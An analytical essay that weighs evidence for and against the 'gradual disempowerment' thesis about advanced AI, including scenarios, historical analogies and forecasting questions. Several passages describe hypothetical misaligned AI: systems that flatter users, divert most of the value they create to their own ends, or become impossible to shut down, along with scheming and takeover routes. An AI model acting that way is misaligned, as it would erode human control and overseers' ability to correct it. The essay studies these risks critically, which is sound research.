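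Greenblatt adds that keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs around 1% of world GDP. A proponent objected that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take closer to 100%. Both can be right because the economy would be growing, and if it grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living for everyone would cost about 1% of output. The question is whether whoever controlled the output would spend it that way.

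People could also keep their property but gradually lose influence, if their wealth grew more slowly than AI-controlled wealth. Suppose people control 95% of all capital and AI-run organizations that answer to nobody control 5%. If people's capital grows by 6% a year after living costs and the organizations' capital grows by 8%, the organizations catch up in nearly 160 years. If the rates are 5% and 15%, they catch up in about 32 years.

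Rising inequality wouldn't settle this dispute, because both sides expect it. Three other observations would be more useful:

- The growth of ordinary people's investments, after spending, compared with the growth of the most heavily automated companies. A persistent gap would support Kulveit, but only if people didn't own those companies.
- What happens when shareholders vote to make an AI-run company do something less profitable. If it complies, their ownership still gives them influence. If managers and AI systems find ways round the vote, the ownership has become a formality.
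- How states treat the savings of people whose work they no longer need. Kulveit's argument implies that protection should weaken as the need for those people falls. Davidson's requires it to hold.

Company accounts and voting records could provide evidence on the first two within years, but evidence on the third might take longer. A state could respect property for decades and then seize it in a crisis, when its owners no longer had wages to fall back on or work to withhold. A long record of protecting property would therefore be reassuring only if it included states that had already stopped depending on their citizens.

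### Which safeguard would fail first?

Roger also asked for a concrete scenario, and he named three properties of today's world that he expects to last and that make complete disempowerment less likely. He asked the paper's authors which one they expected to fail first, and one of them answered.

| Safeguard | What Roger expects | The co-author's response |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment | Developers who want to stop AI systems from lying seriously or tampering with measurements can do so easily | Probably achievable, but much of the harm would come from ruthless optimization, not outright lies |
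| No strong AI rights before full alignment | No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems human-like rights, especially to property, until it is fairly confident that they share human values | Agrees about the law but not about what happens in practice |
| No all-out global war | Nobody finds a war that could destroy humanity worth fighting | Agrees, but the prospect of war could create bad incentives |

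The co-author expected the safeguard on AI rights to matter most and to be the first of the three to start failing. Proponents rarely predict the order in which things will go wrong, and this prediction could be wrong even if disempowerment eventually happened. The co-author warned that the other authors might not agree, and thought that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three safeguards failing completely, so a wrong prediction would not necessarily refute the thesis.

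Being right about the order would also be fairly weak evidence, because someone who picked one of the three at random would be right a third of the time. Even if the co-author's worldview made it certain that rights would go first, a correct prediction would only triple the odds in favour of that worldview over random guessing.

Whether an AI system has gained a right depends on what counts as one. If a legislature allowed an AI system to own a house, everyone would agree that it had gained a right. But the co-author expects competition to push people to give AI systems the power to make decisions before the law changes, and expects supervision to be difficult. An AI could also control a bank account through a person willing to lend their name, or manage assets for an owner who never intervened, without any change in its legal status.

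Roger thinks AI-run organizations could plausibly gain the same legal status as companies, but he expects people to keep the surplus those organizations produce. Some weak states or groups might grant AI systems stronger rights, but he thinks this wouldn't matter if people who opposed such rights still controlled most AI. Another sceptic notes that companies have a financial reason to resist AI rights, because an AI with rights would be more expensive to use.

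In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that letting AI systems own property could make people safer, whereas others see it as the failure of a safeguard. Salib and Goldstein assume that AGI systems will by default pursue goals that people don't want, which puts them in competition with people and could lead to catastrophic violence. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies already can. People and AI systems could then make many small, profitable trades, and both would have more to gain from continuing to trade than from fighting. They compare this to the way economic interdependence tends to promote peace between countries. On this account, a right not to suffer needless harm, such as some animals have, would do little for human safety.

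Roger wants societies to withhold property rights from AI systems until they are confident that the systems are aligned, whereas Salib and Goldstein want to grant these rights because the systems may not be aligned. If a country adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the co-author's prediction about the order might come true, but this alone wouldn't show that people were losing influence. That would also require evidence that AI systems were using their property to gain control over decisions that people used to make.

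The co-author has a related concern about a proposal to pay AI systems that reveal their own misalignment. One such payment makes sense, but many could gradually establish the idea that AI systems own things. Small, well-intentioned steps like this would be worth recording, because no single step would look like a safeguard failing.

The prediction has already failed if any lapse in honesty counts as the start of a breakdown, because basic alignment then began to fail before AI rights did. Another proponent, replying to Davidson, claimed that current AI systems are not aligned. But Roger's safeguard requires only that developers be able to prevent serious deception if they try. He allowed perhaps a 10% chance that they would partly try and still fail, even with systems that weren't scheming against them, and perhaps a 20% chance of scheming by systems able to replace people. A fair comparison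 requires equally strict definitions of failure for all three safeguards.

Early evidence is more likely on this question than on the other three. Laws and court decisions are public, and a country could still repeal the first AI property law if most property remained in human hands. Informal control would be harder to spot, but auditors could ask who can move a company's money and how often a person has stopped a payment. Waiting for certainty would be risky because, as the paper argues and Roger accepts, feedback between failing systems would make any lost safeguard difficult to restore.

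### Will society push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička criticizes the gradual scenarios for treating technology as the main cause of social change and people as onlookers. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of an invention as something that opens a door, leaving people to decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects some people to refuse and thinks this could change how AI develops.

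Jedlička describes how AI could divide a society. People whose jobs or businesses depended on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with a shared interest in expansion. Those who experienced AI mainly as unemployment or a loss of autonomy might organize against them. Emotional attachment to AI could strengthen the first group. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to the robots for comfort when their mothers were away. The second group could draw on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. The experiment shows that people can become attached to machines, but it is weak evidence that such attachment would lead to a political movement.

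Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the decisive moment when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how societies develop, use or govern it. This could happen before AI reaches any particular level of ability, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of disempowerment might then prevent it. That would make the thesis hard to judge, because a society that acted on the warning would look much like one in which the warning had been wrong. Telling them apart would require finding out whether people had changed course or institutions had stayed responsive without special effort.

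Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They expect resistance to weaken as the need for it grows. People might use the state and public opinion to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence both. States might also use AI to shape what citizens believe and do, making it harder for them to organize.

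Davidson is more optimistic because the process is slow. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it unfolded and use AI to help them deal with it. They would also have a very strong incentive to act if everyone stood to lose everything. He thinks this makes it reasonable to leave much of the work until later.

Proponents reply that people often fail to stop things they can see coming. AI companies race each other despite warning about the dangers, and governments have known about climate change for decades. A co-author adds that cooperation involves bargaining. If two countries could save $100 billion by ending an arms race, both might want to end it and still fail because each insisted on $60 billion of the savings. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting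 their AI do as it pleased afterwards. The more leaders accepted, the harder it would be for the rest to compete without doing the same.

Davidson replied that cooperation is easier to sustain because only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly. But in working out the best case for his opponents, he found a serious obstacle to cooperation. Before trusting another country's AI to keep a promise, a country would want its own AI to inspect that AI's code and training data. The other country might refuse because it couldn't check the inspecting AI. A successful inspection agreement between rival states would be strong evidence for Davidson's optimism, and it could be reached well before people lost control.

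Roger raised a different problem for the pessimists, asking why the world is so prosperous if cooperation is so difficult. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks people are generally bad at cooperating, but less of a problem for the 2025 paper, which attributes past prosperity partly to institutions needing people. Both views therefore predict the prosperity we have seen, and their predictions differ only where the need for people has fallen.

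Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize better than the machine-breakers of the nineteenth century did. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that skill would help only while employers could not replace it. One could test this by comparing strikes in occupations where AI can already do most of the work with strikes in similar occupations where it can't. If workers won about as often in both, they must have some source of power besides being needed, such as voters' sympathy. If they won much less often where AI could replace them, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' account of why resistance fails. Enough strikes might happen within a decade to make the comparison, but unions that expected to lose might not strike, so researchers would also have to count disputes that unions settled or abandoned without striking.

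Jedlička's forecast is difficult to falsify. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning, so years of calm wouldn't count heavily against it. He also accepts that a state might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. To test his forecast, one would need to know how long a society could automate most of its work without serious opposition before he would call the gradual scenarios plausible.

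Evidence about whether mass resistance can succeed might come too late. Small movements can show early on whether protest still changes policy, but they can't show whether a much larger one would succeed decades later. An uprising against a state that still relied on human soldiers could win because some of them refused to fire. An uprising that failed after the state had automated its army would settle the dispute, but by then people could no longer use the answer.

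## How proponents answer requests for specific evidence

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly asked for a believable story rather than a falsifier. Roger thought the paper needed more concrete scenarios and more facts like those it gives about oil states. After one of its authors replied, he asked for a "simple caricature scenario" in which each step felt plausible. The scenario had to end with AI systems colonizing the stars for purposes no human endorsed while the remaining people slowly starved, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge.

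In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asked for examples of actions that would harm people but that companies or states would have strong incentives to take, such as ceasing to grow food. He also wanted some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. He found it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power.

In these discussions, no critic seems to have asked outright what observation would change the authors' minds, and the authors didn't volunteer an answer. Duvenaud came closest when he told Greenblatt that it would be a good objection to argue that events will move faster than the paper assumes. That would count against the slow scenario, but it wouldn't be reassuring, since the faster alternative might be a takeover.

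Duvenaud also restated the thesis as a conditional. If machines kept large numbers of people out of work for a long time, he would expect civilization to serve people worse and worse, unless there were "breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation". This is clearer than most of the paper, but if people kept their influence through twenty years of mass unemployment, a proponent could say that a breakthrough in cooperation must have happened. Proponents would need to say beforehand what counts as a breakthrough.

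### The stories on offer

Proponents concede part of the complaint. The co-author who answered Roger agreed that the paper should have spelled out how gradual disempowerment relates to the risk of a takeover. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small permanent income from the machine economy. Roger had asked almost the same question, how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, so an author and a critic agree about what the argument leaves unexplained.

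Duvenaud sketched one possible scenario, in which a family has opted out of the economy and lives in luxury on an acre of land. The government, or those still in the economy, come to see this as decadent, because the same land and energy could support millions of simulated beings that seem more deserving. The scenario explains why someone might want to take the land, but not who would take it or why the owners couldn't stop them.

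On LessWrong, Duvenaud offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue their case. The representatives can't always help create wealth as well as other humans do, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud called this the closest simple analogy he had found and invited people to point out where it fails.

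Whether the monkeys run out of money depends on how fast rents rise. Suppose a monkey's fund earns 5% a year and its rent starts at 1% of the fund. If the rent rises by 10% a year, the money runs out after about 39 years. If it rises by 3% a year, the money never runs out. One could therefore track whether the cost of land, energy and food is growing faster than ordinary people's savings. The analogy is weakest in assuming that the fund doesn't benefit from rising rents, which it would if it owned land.

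Davidson gave the most complete story when he tried to build the best case for a thesis he doubts. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Their AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either, and whoever uses them most freely gains an advantage. People start to believe that it is fine for AI to pursue its own preferences some of the time, and that events 20 years away don't matter. They prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling truthful AI. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own ends.

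Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely. Culture often changes radically because older generations die, and he doesn't expect that here. A proponent replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that the thesis predicts the same for almost everyone.

Davidson's story comes close to what Roger requested, although it depends on misaligned AI and people don't necessarily starve. One could check some of its steps early, such as whether companies withdraw a more truthful model because customers prefer a flattering one. Davidson tried a version in which companies know how to make AI truthful and choose not to, but he doubted that truthfulness would be such a disadvantage in the market, and he expected employees to want truthful models for their own use.

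*The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 draft by a research trainee mentored by Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit, describes eight routes. It assumes that developers can build powerful AI systems that let people shut them down. In one route, people give up the off switch because they come to see AI systems as beings with moral status, or as worthy successors. In another, society depends on the systems so heavily that shutting them down would be catastrophic. In a third, organizations that ever use their veto over AI lose out to those that don't. The draft calls these scenarios "idealised" and "abstracted". One of the eight ends with a few people in power, the ending Roger had ruled out.

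A plausible story shows only that something could happen. If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true, even though every step feels probable. Eight independent routes to disempowerment with a 5% chance each would give a 34% chance of at least one happening, even though each story would sound far-fetched. According to the draft, its routes are likely to interact strongly, so the real figure could be very different. Roger's request is a reasonable way to find out what the draft means, but a good answer should not greatly change anyone's estimate of how likely disempowerment is.

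One proponent defended the lack of detail with a chess analogy: a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not how. This is a good reason not to demand every step in advance. But "the grandmaster will win" is an excellent prediction because chess has rules, an agreed ending and a long record of results. The thesis would need an equally clear outcome before its proponents could leave out the steps leading to it.

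### Explaining the critics

In February 2025, after discussing gradual disempowerment for a year and a half, Kulveit published an essay about the ways he kept seeing people avoid the argument. In what he calls a shell game, people answer a concern about one institution by relying on another. When he says that automation may take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state may stop needing its citizens, they rely on culture and democracy. When he says that culture may drift too, they look for an economic or political solution. In what he calls a flinch, people turn to a more familiar AI risk or start discussing whether machines will ever give better massages than humans.

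The point about shell games is an argument as well as a diagnosis. If three safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If they fail for the same reason, it could be as high as 20%. Kulveit thinks the safeguards share a cause of failure because they all rely on institutions needing people. Davidson asked why three safeguards that start out healthy wouldn't instead keep one another healthy. Either could be right, and the answer should be visible in places where institutions already need people less. Proponents can also play a shell game, by pointing to the state when the economy looks fine and to culture when the state looks fine.

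The flinch is much weaker evidence. Suppose 60% of thoughtful people would dismiss the thesis if it were true, and 80% would if it were false. Each dismissal would then multiply the odds in favour of the thesis by 0.75. Kulveit's explanation is a reason to move that number closer to 1, but not above 1. One researcher, replying to the essay, admitted feeling an impulse to dismiss such concerns in order to justify continuing technical work. Kulveit also suggests that AI companies have little interest in the argument because they designed their plans around technical risks.

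He calls the essay a subjective account that his co-authors have not agreed on, and ends by saying he doesn't know what is really going on. He also says he isn't repeating the case for the thesis, so the essay shouldn't be treated as an answer to a request for evidence.

Co-authors Krueger and Duvenaud disagreed about how to treat Greenblatt's objection, which he posted while admitting that he hadn't read the paper in detail. Krueger thought it "a bit sad" that readers liked the comment so much, since it offered opinions without arguments. Greenblatt agreed and downvoted his own comment. But Duvenaud thought Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper had failed to address directly. More helpfully, he also said what his disagreement with Greenblatt depended on.

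Duvenaud has also asked for specifics himself. Over two years, he asked many people at the major AI companies what a good future after AGI would look like, and almost none of them had thought about it much. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, which he said included almost nothing on power and the state. This should worry anyone who assumes that the companies have a plan. But it is weak evidence that things will go badly, because good outcomes don't always need a plan, and nobody planned the cup of coffee that Kulveit and colleagues themselves use as an example.

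### Kings, aristocrats and oil states

When Davidson argued that owning capital and taxing AI would keep people powerful, Kulveit replied that people might have very little say over income collected in their name. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, which descends from a chain of bodies that have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no real control over the rates or the spending. Kulveit also cited the monarchy to question whether leaders' formal power would keep giving them real power.

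A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed after doing the same. Britain's American colonies won their independence in a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up most of their remaining power without a fight only after these events. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering, which sounds much more like an ordinary AI takeover. This is a strong objection to using the monarchy as evidence that power can be lost gradually without violence.

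Another commenter's explanation suits the thesis better. The commenter said that medieval kings lasted because the lords needed a royal court to settle their disputes, and that this justification disappeared when kings started to gather absolute power for themselves. If this is right, kings lost their position through violence, but the cause was that they had stopped being useful.

The first commenter also saw a possible cultural route. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because hardly anyone as witty was on its side. AI might make wit so plentiful that this would no longer happen. Even if only 1% of the AI systems producing culture favoured people, their work might be about as engaging as the other 99%'s, and people would choose whichever they found more appealing. One could test this by checking whether spending a hundred times as much on persuasive content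 makes it much more persuasive or only slightly more.

The oil states support a different conclusion from the British examples, because hereditary rulers still hold real power in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. These countries fit both the claim that citizens lose influence when a state doesn't need their taxes and Davidson's view that the people at the top keep control. Proponents who cite both the British monarchy and the oil states should say which one a country run largely by AI would resemble, and why. In both cases, power went to other people rather than to AI.

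Duvenaud also uses history to explain democracy. He argues that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies than their rivals. He told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". But slaves and serfs were needed for centuries, and that was not enough to protect them. The thesis can still hold if people were protected by the need for educated workers and willing soldiers, who could leave or refuse. It would then predict that people start to lose influence when institutions stop needing that kind of work, even if those institutions still need many cleaners.

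One of his smaller examples is wrong. To show that governments don't let voters decide when the stakes are high enough, he said that nobody had ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons, but Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962.

### "Already under way"

Some proponents reply that the evidence is already visible. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes a "mild preview" that includes people addicted to chatbots, extreme concentration of wealth, military drones, and algorithms that shape social media. Krueger calls the AI race a "great example" of the reckless and short-sighted decisions he expects, because companies and countries care more about being first than being careful. He also thinks ideologies favouring an AI takeover are beginning to emerge.

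This reply should be the easiest to test, because a process that has already begun should be measurable now, but each example also fits other views. Someone worried about power concentration would also expect concentrated wealth. Countries can also race each other without people losing control, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built nuclear weapons.

Proponents have not said what would show that the process isn't under way. In the case of the AI race, one possible sign would be the leading companies agreeing to slow down and keeping the agreement for several years, even though each could gain by cheating. The race is evidence for Krueger's view if he would count such an agreement against it, but weak evidence at most if he would call the agreement a temporary truce.

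Measuring a decline also requires a starting point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the paper's model but doubts that civilization is still organized around human flourishing, and asks how anyone determined or measured that it is. If institutions stopped serving people before modern AI, AI could not be the original cause.

A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* tried to define the control that people stand to lose. In the extreme version, people have control if whatever they unanimously choose happens. The commenter pointed out that much weaker versions are already false, since even a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. Someone else replied that a supermajority that cared enough could probably get a law passed, and that when it couldn't, this was usually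 because some people had more power than others.

This exchange comes closer to a usable measure than most of the direct answers. Researchers could collect demands from the past several decades that two-thirds of the public supported, and calculate what fraction became law within five years. Without a record like this, nobody can say whether people have less control than they used to, though a fall in the fraction would not show that AI was responsible.

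### Old trend or new break

Proponents disagree about whether gradual disempowerment continues an older process. In the same discussion, a commenter leaned towards "continuation" and contrasted this with Duvenaud, "who would stress that things change once humans become redundant". The commenter suggested that algorithmic trading and marketing were already helping to turn money into influence. Krueger has similarly said that bureaucracies and crude automated systems were gaining power over people before AI. Duvenaud says the difference is that AI removes the need to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run bureaucracies and companies.

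The two readings predict different things for the next few years. The table gives inferences from each, not forecasts that anyone has made.

| What we might see by 2031 | If an old trend is continuing | If the break comes with redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults still have jobs, but governments follow public opinion less than in 2025 | Expected | Surprising |
| Most adults still have jobs, AI use has spread, and governments are as responsive as in 2025 | Counts against it | Expected |
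| A region loses most of its jobs, and its institutions then decline much faster than others | Possible | Expected |
| A region loses most of its jobs, and its institutions keep serving people for years | Counts somewhat against it | Counts heavily against it |

Duvenaud gave Wiblin some idea of when the break might come. If 30% or 40% of people had a huge amount of free time, he expects governments would restrict protest, because the state would collapse if so many people could block roads all day. Governments would also no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power just as they became better able to cause trouble. Duvenaud answered that their strength as activists would provoke the crackdown. His 30–40% is one of the few figures from a proponent that could serve as a threshold, although he didn't offer it as one.

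"Redundant" needs a definition too. In a transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that people will in principle always be employable at some wage. The word therefore can't mean that nobody has a job, but it could mean that most people's work would no longer pay for their food and housing, which statisticians could measure.

Critics need to know which reading they are testing. Suppose someone who believes in continuation gives an 80% chance to a measurable fall in government responsiveness by 2031, while Duvenaud and a sceptic both give it 20%. If responsiveness falls, the odds of continuation against the sceptic's view should quadruple, and if it doesn't, they should drop to a quarter. Either result leaves the odds between Duvenaud's view and the sceptic's unchanged. If supporters don't specify a reading, they could cite continuation if the indicators worsened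 and the break if they didn't, so neither result would count against the thesis.

One LessWrong contributor has warned that some people use "gradual disempowerment" for any slow loss of human power, while their readers take it to mean the specific thesis in the paper. The shared name can make an idea seem to have wider support than it does.

### How much evidence a risk needs

A co-author gave the best defence of the thesis in reply to Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which had compared gradual disempowerment unfavourably with power-seeking AI and AI-assisted coups. The co-author thought this standard was too high, since a threat needs only to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson called that fair and changed the post.

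The co-author is right that a small chance of severe harm can justify attention. A homeowner with a 1 in 500 chance of a fire should buy insurance without knowing how the fire would start. If gradual disempowerment has even a 2% chance of permanently ending human influence, it deserves much more research than it gets, and critics can't dismiss it by showing that it probably won't happen.

But insurers have records of past fires, and they change their prices when the records change. A probability of disempowerment has to be able to change with the evidence too. Suppose a proponent puts it at 10% and thinks companies would race recklessly with a probability of 90% if the thesis is true and 50% if it is false. Seeing companies race should then raise the 10% to about 17%, and seeing them hold back should lower it to about 2%. If a proponent can't name anything that would lower the probability,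 they can't consistently cite the examples of chatbots, drones and races as raising it.

The defence also supports only modest claims, such as that a 2% chance of disempowerment is enough to justify research. It doesn't support the view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that disempowerment is the baseline scenario. That view needs evidence that disempowerment is more likely than not, at least in a world without a takeover.

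## Disempowerment questions that already have resolution rules

Five months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released a question with set thresholds about "administrative disempowerment" in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It lists five things that AI systems might do to people in any one country and resolves as "yes" if at least one of them happens by 2030.

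| What AI systems do | How many people or how much money | For how long | Comparison offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | At least 1% of the population lose access to all or a non-trivial part of their money, or domestic owners lose access to assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime |
| Stop people voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy can't vote, or have their votes thrown out | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction |
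| Restrict travel | More than 3% of residents, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports | 3 months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
| Restrict the internet | More than 10% of the population lose access to the internet or to legal parts of it | 3 months | None |
| Restrict housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens face legal limits on certain types of home or job, or on certain areas | 1 year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

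This is very close to scoreable, lacking only a named source to resolve it. The wording includes quantities, thresholds and a deadline, and forecasters have since given probabilities.

### What the triggers miss

The question started as one expert's idea of a "warning shot", in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration. The expert's scenario also included significant harm and an inadequate response from society. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers left out both conditions, presumably because they are hard to measure. For gradual disempowerment, the response matters most. Suppose an AI system wrongly strikes 5% of voters off the register, and within a month the courts order a new election and the voters remove the government. The question would resolve as "yes", even though the response would be evidence that people could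 still correct their institutions.

FRI also posted the question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* A commenter objected that the triggers are far from what most people would understand by the phrase. The commenter had in mind an AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or force. The complaint about the title is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues don't use "disempowerment" to mean a takeover either.

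The question could easily resolve as "yes" without any loss of human influence. The 800,000 frozen British accounts equal about 1.2% of the UK's population, so ordinary fraud control would have been enough if each account had belonged to a different person, stayed frozen for a year and been picked out by AI. The thresholds are shares of a country's population, and any country counts, so about 100 frozen accounts would be enough in Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 people. A dictator who used AI to keep opponents off the internet would also trigger a "yes", but that is power concentration, in which a human gains influence.

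The question could also resolve as "no" while the thesis was coming true. In the relative version, people keep their savings, travel where they like and still vote, but each election matters less than the last. This would not set off any of the five triggers.

Whoever resolves the question must then decide whether AI was responsible. Suppose a bank's software flags 10,000 accounts, a clerk approves the whole list in an afternoon, and the law requires the bank to freeze every account on it. The question's wording gives no rule for choosing whether to blame the software, the clerk, the bank or the legislature. It also doesn't define "AI systems", so the resolver would have to decide whether to count the simple filters that banks have used for decades. McCaslin and colleagues' trigger for frozen assets covers only AI that someone in the country has deployed or contracted. Manifold's version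 omits this condition, so an attack by a foreign state's AI would count only under Manifold's version.

### Other questions from the same project

Several of FRI's 75 questions are closer to the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues later proposed. The table abridges three of them. Each condition listed is one of several that would be enough on its own for a "yes".

| Indicator in the 2025 paper | Condition in FRI's question | Deadline |
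|---|---|---|
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Companies in the S&P 500 complete 10% of their purchasing through AI with no direct human involvement, according to a survey of their chief executives | 2030 |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | At least three current or former top executives at S&P 500 companies say that AI handles 90% of the duties of a top executive role | 2050 |
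| Close relationships between people and AI | More than half of US adults say they spend more time communicating with AI than with people, outside work | 2070 |

Surveys can settle all three questions, though executives may not know, or may not want to admit, how much they have delegated. In 2023, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) gave the purchasing question a 35% chance of resolving "yes", and experts on AI risk gave it 54%.

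The expert suggestion closest to the gradual disempowerment thesis described runaway capitalism by 2050, with an economy that had grown out of today's and was "getting crazy" while human property owners were still around. FRI never turned it into a question, perhaps for lack of time and perhaps because a question about frozen bank accounts is easier to write.

### How FRI produced and rated the questions

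McCaslin and colleagues ran the project from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them AI risk specialists, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then asked which earlier events, each at least 10% likely, would change that probability most. The answers formed a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens and shows the new probability of extinction on each branch.

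FRI's staff turned the suggestions into questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then selected a small set for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts also took this survey, each answering a few questions.

The researchers rated questions by their *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their mind. An event that would be shocking but is almost impossible usually scores low, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. If *p* is someone's current probability of extinction and *a* is their probability after hearing the answer, the size of the change is

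D(*a*) = *a* × ln(*a* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *a*) × ln((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Dividing it by the most anyone with that *p* could learn gives a percentage. A question whose answer would settle whether extinction will happen would score 100%.

One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the disempowerment happened. To be consistent, the forecaster would have to lower that estimate to about 0.05% if it didn't. The weighted average of D is then about 0.0020 and the maximum is about 0.0079, so the question's score is 25%.

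That score is very high for this survey, and it came from someone who thought the event had a 1 in 200 chance of happening. The superforecasters' average for the question was 3.55%, the highest for any question resolving by 2030. Without this person, the average would have been about 0.5%. Three of the other seven would not have changed their estimate of extinction, and one would have lowered it. In the earlier one-minute round, the same person's answers gave the question a score of only 1.8%.

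The experts also gave this question the highest average score of the 2030 questions, 1.26%, but only five of them rated it. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' average scores. Its rank is therefore a weak reason to treat it as the best question available.

Their comparison with existing questions is better supported. They took popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus, such as whether a large language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, and asked the superforecasters to rate them in the same way. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Removing the one outlying answer would lower the interview questions' average only from about 1.2% to 0.8%. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the gap isn't surprising, since the interview questions were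 designed to be informative about extinction and the popular ones were chosen for other reasons. Even at 1.2%, someone who learned the answer to a typical interview question would remain almost as uncertain about extinction as before.

All these scores concern extinction, so a question could score low and still be informative about gradual disempowerment. The purchasing question scored 0.02% with superforecasters, who saw no connection between AI buying office supplies and human extinction. Nobody asked them whether the answer would change their view of who controls the economy.

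It isn't obvious whether a warning shot should make people more or less worried. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked why the experts thought administrative disempowerment would make extinction more likely, since it might frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that the sample was very small and that the experts may have expected this kind of harm to provoke little reaction or to be hard to recover from. In another FRI study, worried experts said that warning shots that killed many people would make them less pessimistic. Proponents of gradual disempowerment would need to say in advance which reaction they expect.

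### The forecasts so far

| Who | When | Number of people | Chance of administrative disempowerment by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in FRI's survey | 2023 | 8 | 16% |
| Experts in FRI's survey | 2023 | 5 | 37% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 16 | 7.9% |
| Manifold | December 2025 | 5 | 34% |

The 7.9% in Metaculus' question of the same title is the most useful of these, though there was a wide range of 3% to 23% around it. Manifold's 34% deserves very little weight because its five traders had staked a total of 65 units of play money, and the price was the same in March 2025 as in December. In May 2026, the chance of near-extinction by 2100 in a linked Manifold market with two traders was 34% if administrative disempowerment happens and 8% if it doesn't.

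If none of the triggers has occurred when the question closes, Metaculus' forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.006 and the experts' about 0.137. This would count slightly against the experts' judgement about near-term harms, but hardly against Kulveit and colleagues, who did not predict that AI would lock people out of their bank accounts by 2030.

A question can also give up precision to stay closer to the ordinary meaning of its subject. Manifold's *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth* leaves the verdict to its author, who will look at pay gaps, the distribution of power and media coverage. It resolves as "yes" if the world looks "very different and very bad". Most people would know what that means, but they could only check the verdict by asking the author.

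### How much could 2030 settle?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also looked for ways to bring the two sides of the wider AI risk debate together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" from 2023, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were experts worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried expert 31.

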